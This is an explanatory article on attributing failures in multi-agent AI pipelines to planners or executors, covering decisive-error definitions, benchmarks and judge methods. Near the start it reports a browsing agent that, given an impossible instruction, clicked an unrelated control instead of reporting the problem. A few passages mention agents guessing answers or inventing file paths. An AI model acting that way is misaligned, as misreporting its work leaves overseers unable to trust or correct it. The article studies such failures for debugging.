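# Separating planner error from executor error in multi-agent AI pipelines

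## How planners and executors work together, and why a success rate cannot assign blame

In a multi-agent AI system, several agents, most of them running on large language models, share the work of a single task. One common design has a planner, which divides the task and instructs the other agents, and executors, which carry out those instructions. Much of the literature calls these roles orchestrator and subagent, or lead agent and worker. When such a system fails, the cause may be the plan, the execution, a poor fit between the two, or something outside both. Failure attribution means identifying the agent, and often the step, responsible for a failed run.

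*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces a run step by step that shows how awkward it can be to assign blame. The system had to find a particular web page, and the year it needed was 2015. After scrolling failed, the planner turned to the website's calendar and told the browsing agent, the executor that operates a web browser, to click the control for that year. No such control existed, because the calendar could not filter by year. Instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked a different control unrelated to 2015. The run stayed stuck in the calendar, went through two more changes of plan, and stopped when a content filter at the language-model service returned an error.

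Ma and colleagues judged that both agents had failed at the calendar and that it would be wrong to blame only one. A planner that understood the page better would not have given the instruction, and if the browsing agent had reported accurately, the planner could have dropped the idea one step later. Given how the run ended, it is unclear whether correcting either agent would have made it succeed.

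### One task, from request to answer

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on anything outside itself. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits as the reason for turning models into agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes in the current situation, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a file reader, and then uses the result to choose the next action. The program around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools and retries, is called its scaffold.

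The run with the missing control came from a general-purpose Microsoft system, which *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The system has a planner and four executors: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code, and one, which contains no language model, runs that code in a console. Suppose a user asks for a survey of last month's papers on AI safety, with a short slide presentation. The planner first lists the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, and its guesses. It then writes a list of steps in ordinary language and assigns each one to an executor: search for abstracts, download the papers, read and summarise them, and build the slides.

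For attributing errors, the plan is best defined as everything the planner hands over: the subtasks, their order, their assignment to executors, the instructions, and the information passed on. By this definition, a plan with sensible steps is still flawed if one of its instructions is careless.

The planner then tells the browsing agent to find and download the papers. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, because the planner can decide what to do but cannot operate the web page, so it depends on another agent to act and describe the result. The browsing agent turns the request into one action, such as a search or a click, and reports back with a screenshot and a written description of the page. After each report, the planner checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating the same steps, and whether it is making progress. It also decides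 which agent should act next and with what instruction.

If the downloads keep failing, a counter of stalled steps goes up. Once it passes two, the planner analyzes what went wrong, revises its facts and its list of steps, clears the executors' working memory and starts again, perhaps with a different source for the papers. The cycle ends when the planner marks the task complete or the system reaches a limit on time or attempts. The trace records every message, tool call and result in order.

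Planning continues during execution. The planner acts again after every report, and these reports are its only information about the web page, so a misleading report can lead a competent planner to give a bad instruction. Neither the planner nor the executors have to follow the written steps exactly.

Newer systems do this on a much larger scale. The feature described in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (May 2026) runs tens to hundreds of executors in parallel within one session. Qi and colleagues point out that a small local error, such as an invented fact or a misdirected message, can spread from one exchange to the next until its origin is hard to find.

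### Where a failure can come from

The simplest case is a bad plan carried out well. In two of the runs that Ma and colleagues annotated, the planner told the file-reading agent to process a PDF, although it was unclear whether the browsing agent had downloaded it. The file-reading agent tried and got the response "File not found". The blame is not entirely the planner's, because the browsing agent had left this unclear, and the annotators marked both runs as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a clearer example. Early versions of the planner gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". The executors each interpreted this reasonably, but one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

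An executor can also fail when the plan is good. In another of the annotated runs, the planner told the file-reading agent to unzip a file, and the agent did not do it. The planner then changed approach and supplied its own code, which the console ran, but the code was incorrect. A single label for the whole run would leave out either the executor's error or the planner's.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for assigning blame when a run gets stuck in a loop. The planner is responsible if it keeps issuing the same command despite error messages, and the executor is responsible if it still fails while the planner keeps proposing valid changes of tool or strategy. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether those changes were valid.

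The planner and the executor may both be at fault, as with the calendar. In a similar run, a text-recognition step missed some of the text. The planner did not check the output and told the browsing agent to continue, and the browsing agent guessed the answer.

A plan can also be reasonable in general but impossible for the particular executor that receives it. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the browsing agent was told to jump straight to the bottom of an article and look for references. It had no tool for that, so it scrolled one page and stopped before reaching the bottom. The instruction would have suited almost any other browser operator.

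Software repair offers better evidence that a plan's value depends on which model follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of one coding agent, using four language models and eight versions of a written plan. The standard plan was to locate the bug, reproduce it with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The study used a single agent with no planner, but because the plan was fixed, it shows how the same plan affects different models. Removing the validation step hurt GPT-5 mini badly and DeepSeek-V3 only slightly. Adding runs of the project's existing tests, a common good practice, hurt DeepSeek-V3 more than GPT-5 mini, which was already running such tests without being told to. Statisticians call this an interaction. For planners and executors, it can be called a pair effect, meaning the part of a result that comes from the combination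 of the two rather than from either alone.

Some failures are neither agent's fault. One of the annotated runs was blocked by a website's check that visitors are human, and errors from the model service cut short several others. A task may also be impossible with the tools available. Anthropic mentions an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's internal chat. A better planner might have found a way round the blocked website, though, so a failure can safely be blamed on neither agent only when there was no way to reach the answer.

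In the remaining case, a capable executor may rescue a bad plan, and because the run succeeds, the bad plan does not show up among the failures. When Liu and colleagues instructed the coding agent to patch first and write the reproducing test afterwards, the model Devstral-small kept writing the test first. This was only a partial rescue, since it still solved somewhat fewer problems than under the standard order. Fourney and colleagues saw more inventive workarounds when they removed executors from their system to measure what each contributed. With no agent to run code, the file-reading agent read the program and reasoned out what it would print. Without the file reader, the remaining agents looked for an online PDF viewer. The planner was still giving instructions in these runs, so it may deserve some of the credit, and planners can presumably rescue executors too. An evaluator who studies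 only failed runs will miss the bad plans that turned out well and overrate the planner.

### One number, two unknowns

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual practice of scoring a system on whether it completes the task, because that score mixes the quality of the plan with the ability of the workers, the reliability of the tools and noise. Even with perfect tools and no noise, the score would still not separate the quality of the plan from the ability of the workers.

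Let *p* be the probability that the planner produces a sound plan and *e* the probability that the executor carries out a sound plan correctly. If we assume for now that an unsound plan always fails, the success rate is *p* × *e*. When an evaluator observes a success rate of 54%, many combinations of *p* and *e* could have produced it, and they require different repairs.

| Sound plans (*p*) | Sound plans carried out (*e*) | Success rate | With a flawless planner | With a flawless executor |
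|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 54% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 54% | 72% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 54% | 90% | 60% |

More runs of the same pairing will not help. They make the 54% more precise and leave the split exactly where it was.

If the same planner works with a second executor on the same tasks and 72% succeed, dividing the two success rates cancels *p*. The second executor's *e* is therefore 0.72 / 0.54, or four thirds, of the first's, which means it is a third more likely to carry out a sound plan. The two rates also narrow the range for the planner. Because no executor's *e* can exceed 1, *p* must be at least 0.72, which rules out the bottom row of the table and puts the first executor's *e* between 0.54 and 0.75. Pairings that share a component allow us to compare one executor with another or one planner with another. However, even with more pairings, the exact levels remain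 unknown, because multiplying every planner's figure by some constant and dividing every executor's by the same constant leaves all the success rates unchanged.

This works only if one thing changes at a time. Fourney and colleagues ran their system with GPT-4o throughout, then again with the reasoning model o1-preview in both the part of the planner that writes and revises the plan and the executor that writes code. Success on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The gain could have come from better plans, better code or both. It could also have been chance, because the margins of error were more than five points either side.

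*Delegent* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to a clean swap of executors. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) leads each coding task and hands easy parts of it to a small model. Spending on the frontier model fell by 67% with a 27-billion-parameter small model and by 66% with a 2-billion-parameter one, and a short instruction kept even the smaller one from losing tasks. But that instruction left the main coding to the frontier model, so the small models may have done little of the work on which they would differ. Comparing executors under one planner tests them only on the work that planner delegates, so the similar results don't show that the two small models are equally able.

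The success rate also depends on how often an executor rescues an unsound plan. If an executor succeeds with probability *r* when the plan is unsound, the success rate becomes *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. If a planner with *p* = 0.5 is paired with two executors that each carry out 90% of sound plans, but one rescues 18% of unsound plans and the other 54%, their success rates are 54% and 72%. These are the same two figures as before, even though both executors are equally good at following sound plans.

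### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In the table's first row, where the success rate is 54%, replacing the planner can add at most six points, while replacing the executor could add up to thirty-six. Teams have to make this choice with poor information. Anthropic's users complained that its research agents were missing obvious information, and its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added full tracing.

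User complaints don't reliably show how errors divide between planning and execution. Among the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, and only 1.8% concerned an agent that made an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan. These reports came from people handing work to agents, rather than from planners handing work to executors. Users can also easily notice when an agent departs from an agreed plan, but when it faithfully follows a poor plan, they may just think the task is hard.

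A planner's instructions can fail because the executor lacks the tools to carry them out. Ma and colleagues tried to repair failed runs by editing the planner's messages, but in three runs this produced no clear result. They then gave the browsing agent a way to scroll to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDFs. After that, edits to the planner's messages were enough to solve all three. Retraining the planner to write better instructions would have done little for those runs while the browsing agent could not follow them.

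## Deciding what counts as a planner error

A team that asks whether the planner is at fault may want to know which component caused a particular failure, how much each component contributes to failures on average, or which repair would help most. These questions need different methods and can have different answers, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a planner and an executor answer 100 questions about company accounts and get 60 right. In 10 of the 40 failures, the planner names the wrong year's report and the executor reads it correctly. In the other 30, the executor misreads a figure on a scanned page. For 24 of those 30 questions, the same folder contains a spreadsheet with the same figures, and the executor reads spreadsheets reliably.

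In one of the runs with the wrong year, the planner caused the failure. On average, though, the executor is the weaker component. Replacing it with a typical executor would raise the score from 60 to 78, while replacing the planner with a typical one would lower it to 55. The best repair is to add a line to the planner's prompt telling it to ask for the spreadsheet whenever one exists. That would fix 24 runs and raise the score to 84, but it would not fix the run with the wrong year.

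### Two definitions of the fatal mistake

For a single failed run, much later work starts from the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ (tau) stand for the whole trace, and let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The pair (*i*, *t*) stands for a mistake that agent *i* makes at step *t*. Now replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the later steps adjust. Call the resulting trace τ(*i*, *t*). The mistake is a decisive error, or in symbols Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1, if

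*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. When several mistakes pass this test, the rule selects the one with the smallest *t* as the principal cause.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends largely on how the later steps change once it is corrected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues specify that they change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this removes every later mistake too, so the first mistake on any solvable task is always decisive, even if the system later repaired it. Under a more useful reading, the agents continue from the corrected step as they normally would and may make further mistakes. Ma and colleagues do this when they edit a failed run and restart it.

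Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, ask instead when failure became inevitable. Their definition underlies TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Write *T*(≤*t*) for the trace up to and including step *t*, and *C* for the set of all feasible ways the run could continue from there. *T*′ is any one of those continuations, the sign ⊕ joins it to the steps already taken, and Ω gives the outcome of the complete run: 1 for success and 0 for failure, the opposite of *Z*. The failure step is the smallest *t* for which

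Ω(*T*(≤*t*) ⊕ *T*′) = 0 for every *T*′ in *C*.

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

The two definitions are easy to confuse. *CORRECT* (2025) describes a decisive error as one that makes success impossible, but its formula defines it as one whose correction would bring success. A five-step trace, one of the 24 avoidable failures in the invented case, shows the difference. The true revenue is 310 million.

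| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it rescue the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the executor to take the revenue from the scanned report | Yes, if asking for the scan was a mistake | Yes |
| 2 | Executor | Misreads 310 as 370 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Executor | Reports 370 to the planner | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Planner | Tells the executor to check the figure against the printed total, then submit it | No mistake to correct | Yes |
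| 5 | Executor | Submits 370 without checking | Yes | No |

If the planner was wrong to request the scan, the earliest decisive error is at step 1 and the planner is responsible. If the request was reasonable, the earliest decisive error is the misreading at step 2 and the executor is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is at step 5, because until then the executor could still have made the check and found the error.

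*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for handoffs between agents. If the instruction already contained the decisive error and the recipient followed it without correcting it, the instruction is the root of the failure. The recipient's own step is the root only if the recipient departed from the instruction or added a new error. This rule gives a third answer for the same trace, probably step 2, because the instruction did not contain the wrong figure.

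In real runs, the two definitions often select different steps. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked both the decisive error and the point where recovery was no longer possible in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. After 60.9% of the decisive errors, the agent had at least one more step in which it could have recovered. In one run, a command to change directory failed silently at step 2, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong place. These agents worked alone, so the figures don't show how often the two definitions select different agents.

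The judgment also depends heavily on what "feasible" means. A language model could in principle write the right answer at any point, so on a strict reading, failure becomes inevitable only when the run ends or an agent does something irreversible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that by "unrecoverable" they mean only that they saw no recovery. An evaluator could apply the idea in practice by restarting the run many times from each step and finding where the success rate drops close to zero.

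Chen and colleagues also state a condition that their formula omits. An agent that misses another agent's error is to blame only if checking was explicitly its job. In the trace, checking was its job because the planner requested it at step 4. Without that request, the formula would still select step 5, but under the stated condition the blame would presumably move back to the misreading.

### Why the earliest error is so often the plan

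Because the plan comes before execution, the planner is responsible under the earliest-error rule whenever a better plan would have rescued the run by avoiding an executor's weakness. In the invented case, the planner would be responsible for 34 of the 40 failures: the 10 with the wrong year and the 24 where a spreadsheet was available. The executor would be responsible for only six, although flawless reading would have rescued 30.

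The bias is stronger in critics who can think of cleverer plans, because they can find a planning error in almost any failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They trace such disagreements to the different strategies the experts have in mind. In their example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another is content for it to start by writing code.

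Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failed run. Choosing the earliest breaks the tie between them but doesn't show which mistake was more serious. It can even select a mistake that did no lasting harm. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Zhang, Yin and colleagues' label marks a step from which the system recovered. The planner had switched from the browsing agent to the file reader, but the run failed only later, when an agent invented a file path.

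It is unclear how much the bias affects published labels. In the hand-built system that Zhang, Yin and colleagues studied, annotators blamed the browsing agent, an executor, most often. But the guidelines told them to first choose the agent that made "the most serious" mistake and then choose a step by that agent, which is a different rule from the formula. In TraceElephant, planners account for 18–29% of failures, again under another definition. Neither count shows how blame would be divided if annotators strictly applied the earliest-error rule.

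The best defence of the rule is that later errors are often consequences of earlier ones. An executor sent to the wrong report will read and report the wrong figures, and perhaps chart them, but the chart is not the source of the failure. *SearchAuditor* (2026) instructs judges to find the point where the failing path becomes established and later errors mostly continue it. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the earliest decisive error is the most actionable point for repair.

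The defence is stronger in a planner–executor system, because the planner's job is to get the task done with the executors it has, which includes working around their weaknesses. In the invented case, applying the rule identifies the prompt change that fixes 24 runs. The rule is therefore useful for choosing repairs, but it is less reliable for judging which component performed badly, because it assumes the planner could have known about the executors' weaknesses.

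### The same plan in different hands

Whether an instruction is a mistake depends on what will carry it out. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) scores the same plans with different amounts of help from the executor. A language model receives a written description of a small grid world and a mission, such as opening a green door and then picking up a red ball, and writes a list of subgoals. A conventional program then carries out the list. Under one score, the program may insert subgoals that the model left out, and under another it may not. The program is not given the mission, so it can add missing steps on the way to the door but cannot add picking up the ball if the plan omits it.

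On long missions, the share of plans that worked without help fell to zero, but the models' plans were still good enough for the gap-filling program to complete the missions. An evaluator whose executor followed the plans literally would conclude that the planner could not plan these missions at all, while one whose executor filled in gaps would find the same plans adequate.

Good plans therefore differ between executors. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into small questions for an inexpensive model and combines the answers with code. The system was likely to reword or split questions that the model could not answer reliably, and weaker models ended up with more questions. The versions built for the weakest model also worked on other models without further tuning, so writing for a weak executor may be the safer choice when the planner is unsure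 which executor will do the work.

Even the format of a plan may matter, though the evidence is thin. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested every planner–executor pairing of three models on 158 hard web tasks. As executors, GPT 4.1-mini generally did better with plans in continuous prose, and Qwen 2.5-VL with checklists. But when GPT 4.1-mini planned for Qwen, Qwen solved about 12 tasks at least once in five attempts with checklists and about 8 with prose, a difference of only about four tasks.

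A failed run is also poor evidence about a plan the executor did not follow. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents using a generic plan-then-act method followed the structure of their declared plan in only 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks.

Blame also depends on what the planner knew. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) treats delegation as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for relying on someone whose knowledge and abilities differ from one's own. If the executor is described only as able to read PDFs, asking it to read a scanned PDF is reasonable, and the fault lies with the executor or with whoever wrote the description. If the planner has already seen it misread two scans in the same run, the same instruction is careless. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly instructs its judge to favour the first step at which an agent had enough information to proceed correctly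 but still introduced the error.

An evaluator can also vary what the planner knows. *DecisionBench* (2026) gives the planner a list of ten other models, with the top three strengths and two worst weaknesses of each, in some conditions and withholds it in another. If planning errors fall when the list is present, missing information was causing some of them. An evaluator doesn't need to know this to choose a repair, because the line about spreadsheets helps whether or not the planner could have known that it needed one.

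### Choosing the reference component

To measure how much a planner contributes, an evaluator has to compare it with a reference component, which is the planner or executor that replaces the one being judged. In the invented case, where the current pair scores 60, the verdict depends on which reference the evaluator chooses.

| Reference | Score with the reference planner and the current executor | Score with the current planner and the reference executor | Verdict |
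|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 94 | 90 | The planner falls further short |
| Average | 55 | 78 | The executor is well below average, the planner slightly above |
| Cheapest available | 40 | 55 | Both beat the cheap option, the planner by more |

The perfect planner scores 94 because it always names the right year and uses every available spreadsheet. Without information about the executor's poor performance on scans, it might reach only 70, and the executor would then have the larger shortfall. "Perfect" therefore needs a definition that specifies what information the planner has. The two shortfalls in the table, 34 and 30, add up to more than the 40 failures because 24 of the failed runs would succeed with either a perfect planner or a perfect executor. The Shapley value is one way to divide these 24 runs between the two components. It is the average value a component adds over all orders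 in which the perfect components could be put in place.

Comparing a planner with a perfect reference shows how much it could improve, but the evaluator usually has to approximate that reference, for instance with plans written by people. A team deciding whether its planner is worth the price learns more by comparing it with the cheapest alternative. An average reference is good for ranking components, but the ranking can change when new models are added to the pool.

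Published comparisons disagree on whether the planner or the executor matters more. *PEAR* (2025) found that a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor. Pipelines with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner scored only about 30% with either of two executors, while pipelines with the same model as executor under a stronger planner scored about 50%. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), by contrast, found that a larger execution model raised accuracy more than a larger planning model did. The two papers used different tasks and models, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the disagreement.

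The reference can also be a missing plan or an executor that does nothing. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, allow either an agent that does nothing or a frozen model as the baseline, and warn that the choice is critical in teams of different specialised models. In the invented case, replacing the executor with one that does nothing would lose all 60 successes, which would make the current executor look responsible for the entire score. Removing the plan is more informative if the executor can attempt the task alone. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) measures how much a plan improves results over having no plan. It uses two related executors of different ability so that a plan cannot score well merely by suiting one of them.

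Before choosing a measure, the evaluator has to settle the question in the middle column of the table below. Tests of repairs should include tasks that already succeed, since a change that fixes some runs may break others.

| Question | What to settle first | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which mistake started this failure? | What counts as a mistake, given what the agent knew | Earliest decisive error |
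| Who missed the last chance to save this run? | Which continuations are feasible, and whose job it was to check | First step after which every continuation fails |
| Did the executor inherit the error or introduce it? | What the instruction said | Comparison of the instruction with the executor's action |
| How much could a better planner or executor add? | What a perfect component would know | Gain from a perfect reference, with the same partner and tasks |
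| Is this component better than the alternatives? | Whether the alternative is average or the cheapest available | Difference in success rate, with the same partner and tasks |
| Which repair would help most? | Which repairs are available, and their cost | Change in success rate after each repair, over all tasks |

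## Labelling failures by reading the trace

The usual way to find out whether the planner or an executor caused a failure is to read the finished trace and decide which was responsible. The reader can be a person or a language model, which is then called a judge. This method avoids running the system again, but it also means the reader never sees what would have happened if the suspected step had gone differently. Any label of a decisive error based on the trace alone is therefore an informed guess about that outcome.

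Most research on this starts from Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 together with their definition of a decisive error. It has 184 labelled failures from 127 systems, but one program, CaptainAgent, assembled 126 of those systems. Each was a small team built for a single task, and each contributed one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 failures all come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with a permanent planner, and their logs run to as many as 130 steps. These 58 are the relevant ones for dividing blame between a fixed planner and its executors.

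Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes of labour per failure. To decide whether a browsing agent had missed information, they had to check the websites themselves. In the first round, each trace went to one expert, who named an agent and a step and noted any doubt. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. Their guidelines required them to blame exactly one agent, even if none had made an obvious mistake.

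### Three ways for a model to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to language models, using three procedures:

- **Whole log at once.** The judge receives the task and the complete trace in one prompt. It names the responsible agent, the step of that agent's first mistake and the reason.
- **Step by step.** The judge sees the trace up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. Each time it answers whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution. The first "yes" ends the search, and the agent that acted at that step gets the blame.
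- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace is more likely to contain the critical mistake. The procedure discards the other half and repeats until one step remains. A trace of 130 steps takes eight questions.

The table shows the results for the 58 Magentic-One failures with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over tests where the judge was given the correct answer to the task and tests where it was not. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read text.

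| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | – |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 33.6% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Averaged over both parts of the dataset, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The first result came from reading the whole log, and the second from going through it step by step. A random guess would find the step 11.6% of the time on the same average, so 14.2% is barely better than chance.

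Each procedure fails differently. A judge with the whole log can compare the agents' behaviour but struggles to pick one step out of a long text. In binary search, choosing the wrong half once permanently excludes the right answer. A judge that goes step by step has to decide on each step before seeing its consequences, and false alarms add up. If it wrongly flags one sound step in twenty, it reaches a decisive error at step 40 without a false alarm only about 14% of the time (0.95³⁹). Since the planner acts first, some of those false alarms will fall on a sound opening plan.

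The 2025 figures were low partly because the model miscounted steps. When Ma and colleagues repeated the whole-log test, GPT-4o named a step number beyond the end of the trace in 13.8% of the Magentic-One cases. They numbered the steps in the log and added the annotators' guidelines to the prompt, and step accuracy on the Magentic-One cases rose from 6% to 24% when the model was also given the task's correct answer. Most of the gain came from the numbering.

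### Results from 2026

Newer methods impose more structure on the reading. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, divides a trace into subtasks and has a model write down what each should have produced. It then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short to find the step that introduced the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer, traces the information in it back to its sources, and searches separately for loops. The judge then considers at most four suspect steps and estimates which one, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

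*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the trace through the open model Qwen3.5-27B and records the model's internal activations at each step, rather than asking a model for a verdict. A small network, trained on labelled failures, turns these activations into a score for every step. The method finds the faulty step well but gives no reasons, so an evaluator still has to work out what went wrong at the chosen step and whose fault it was.

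| Method on Who&When | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2, correct answer supplied | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2, no correct answer | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Liao and colleagues with GPT-4o, no correct answer | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues with Qwen3.5-27B | – | 33.3% | – | 45.4% |

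These are large gains over 2025, but the differences between the new methods are small. On the Magentic-One failures, step accuracies of 29.3% and 32.8% mean 17 and 19 correct out of 58, with a margin of error of about twelve points. The scores also depend on the model and on who runs the test. When Jin and colleagues ran CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found the faulty step in 24.1% of the Magentic-One failures and 39.8% of the others. Liao and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models they tried, perhaps because they had fitted their prompts to it.

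Who&When and CHIEF also define the target step differently. Who&When's labels are supposed to mark the earliest decisive error. CHIEF's final prompt tells the judge to prefer the first step that makes recovery hard over the earliest deviation, which is closer to the definition behind TraceElephant. A method can therefore lose points on Who&When even if it correctly identifies the step that fits its own definition.

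Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The inputs are important for separating planner error from executor error, because a reader who cannot see an executor's input cannot tell whether a requirement reached it. GPT-4o, given tools for looking up individual steps, identified the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, nobody could reliably assign blame from the outputs alone.

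Letting the judge restart runs from suspect steps raised its step accuracy on TraceElephant to 33.3%. Among methods that only read the trace, Jin and colleagues' reached 35.7% on the CaptainAgent failures and 27.0% on the Magentic-One failures. Chen and colleagues' earlier judge reached 30.8% on the Magentic-One failures, but it was also given the correct answers.

### Failures made to order

Human labels are expensive and open to dispute, so some researchers create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) injected one error into each of a set of successful runs, producing 12,326 failures with a known origin. Judges do much better on these. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, read the traces step by step and found the faulty step in 63.6% of the injected failures that Jin and colleagues used as test cases, compared with 32.0% in Who&When's generated teams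 and 19.0% in its Magentic-One runs. Jin and colleagues' own network reached 91.4% on the injected failures after training on others from *Who&When Pro*.

Some of this difference is due to the number of steps to choose from. A random guess finds the injected error 25.7% of the time, against 5.7% for the natural failures of Magentic-One. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because a random guess still finds 16.4% of the errors on the generated teams, where the trained network found only 45.4%. An inserted mistake may also stand out from the text around it, and a network trained on thousands of them can learn what they look like.

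Who&When Pro injects one error into each run, so each failure has only one culprit. This excludes failures where the planner gave a careless instruction and the executor also carried it out carelessly, as well as failures where nobody can say which was at fault. A high score therefore shows that a judge can find a single planted mistake, which is easier than dividing the blame between planner and executor in a natural failure.

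### Planner errors may be harder to find

A judge that recognises executor errors but misses planner errors can still have a high overall accuracy. Accuracy figures for each role are scarce. Chen and colleagues report that their judge correctly identified the planner in 38% of the Magentic-One failures it caused. For the CaptainAgent runs, they report 53% for data-processing agents, which they describe as high, and 22% for agents that searched the web. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall agent accuracy of about 67% on the same systems, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy differs between planner and executor errors.

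In the Magentic-One runs, the judge was more accurate when the decisive step came later in the trace. It found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the early part, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those in the late part. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, becomes apparent only after later steps have failed, whereas late failures tend to leave a visible contradiction or error message.

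Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that the wrong verdicts of several methods clustered on certain agents, including the browsing agent in Magentic-One and the checking agents in the generated teams. They attribute this to earlier mistakes first becoming visible when these agents act. These agents are also among those most often at fault, so some clustering would occur even without a bias.

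A bias of this kind distorts totals as well as single verdicts. Let π be the true share of failures that the planner caused. Let *a* be the share of those that the judge correctly blames on the planner, and *b* the share of all other failures that it wrongly blames on the planner. The judge's tally will then show a planner share of

*q* = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*.

Suppose the planner caused 30% of failures, and the labeller blames it for a fraction *a* = 0.38 of those and, say, *b* = 0.10 of the rest. The tally then attributes only 18% of failures to the planner. An evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from a hand-labelled sample and recover the true share with π = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), where *q* is the tallied share. The correction is only as good as the hand labels, and it becomes very unstable when *a* and *b* are close.

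Zhang and colleagues argue that tallies are more dependable than single verdicts, because all three of their procedures correctly identified the agent that caused most Magentic-One failures. But this was the browsing agent, which a judge biased towards blaming visible agents would also have ranked first.

Adding judges helps if their mistakes differ. In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, one judge proposes a culprit and three evaluators reconsider the trace, each stating its confidence. The method then picks the agent and step with the highest total confidence. If one evaluator blames the planner's step 4 with confidence 0.9, and two blame the executor's step 7 with 0.6 and 0.5, the method picks the executor's step, which has a total of 1.1. The researchers then use these verdicts to train the judge. With the small model Qwen-7B, the trained judge named the right agent in 69% of test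 failures from the generated teams and the right step in 38%. Much of the gain came from moving from one evaluator to three, and using five or seven brought no consistent improvement. One likely reason is that the evaluators share a model and all see the judge's first guess, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### A second look at the labels

All these accuracies depend on the human labels being right. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One failures, all on GAIA questions, and judged the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the trace contained several attempts with different strategies, each with its own possible decisive error. In five, planner and executor faults were entangled, as in the run with the missing calendar control. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

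They then compared how often two models agreed with the original labels:

| Judge | 14 uncertain cases: correct step | 15 certain cases: correct step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

The newer model did better than the older one where the labels were firm and worse where they were doubtful. This could be because a better judge disagrees with bad labels more often, but with so few cases it could also be chance. The two groups also differ in other ways, since traces with several attempts are longer and harder for anyone to judge.

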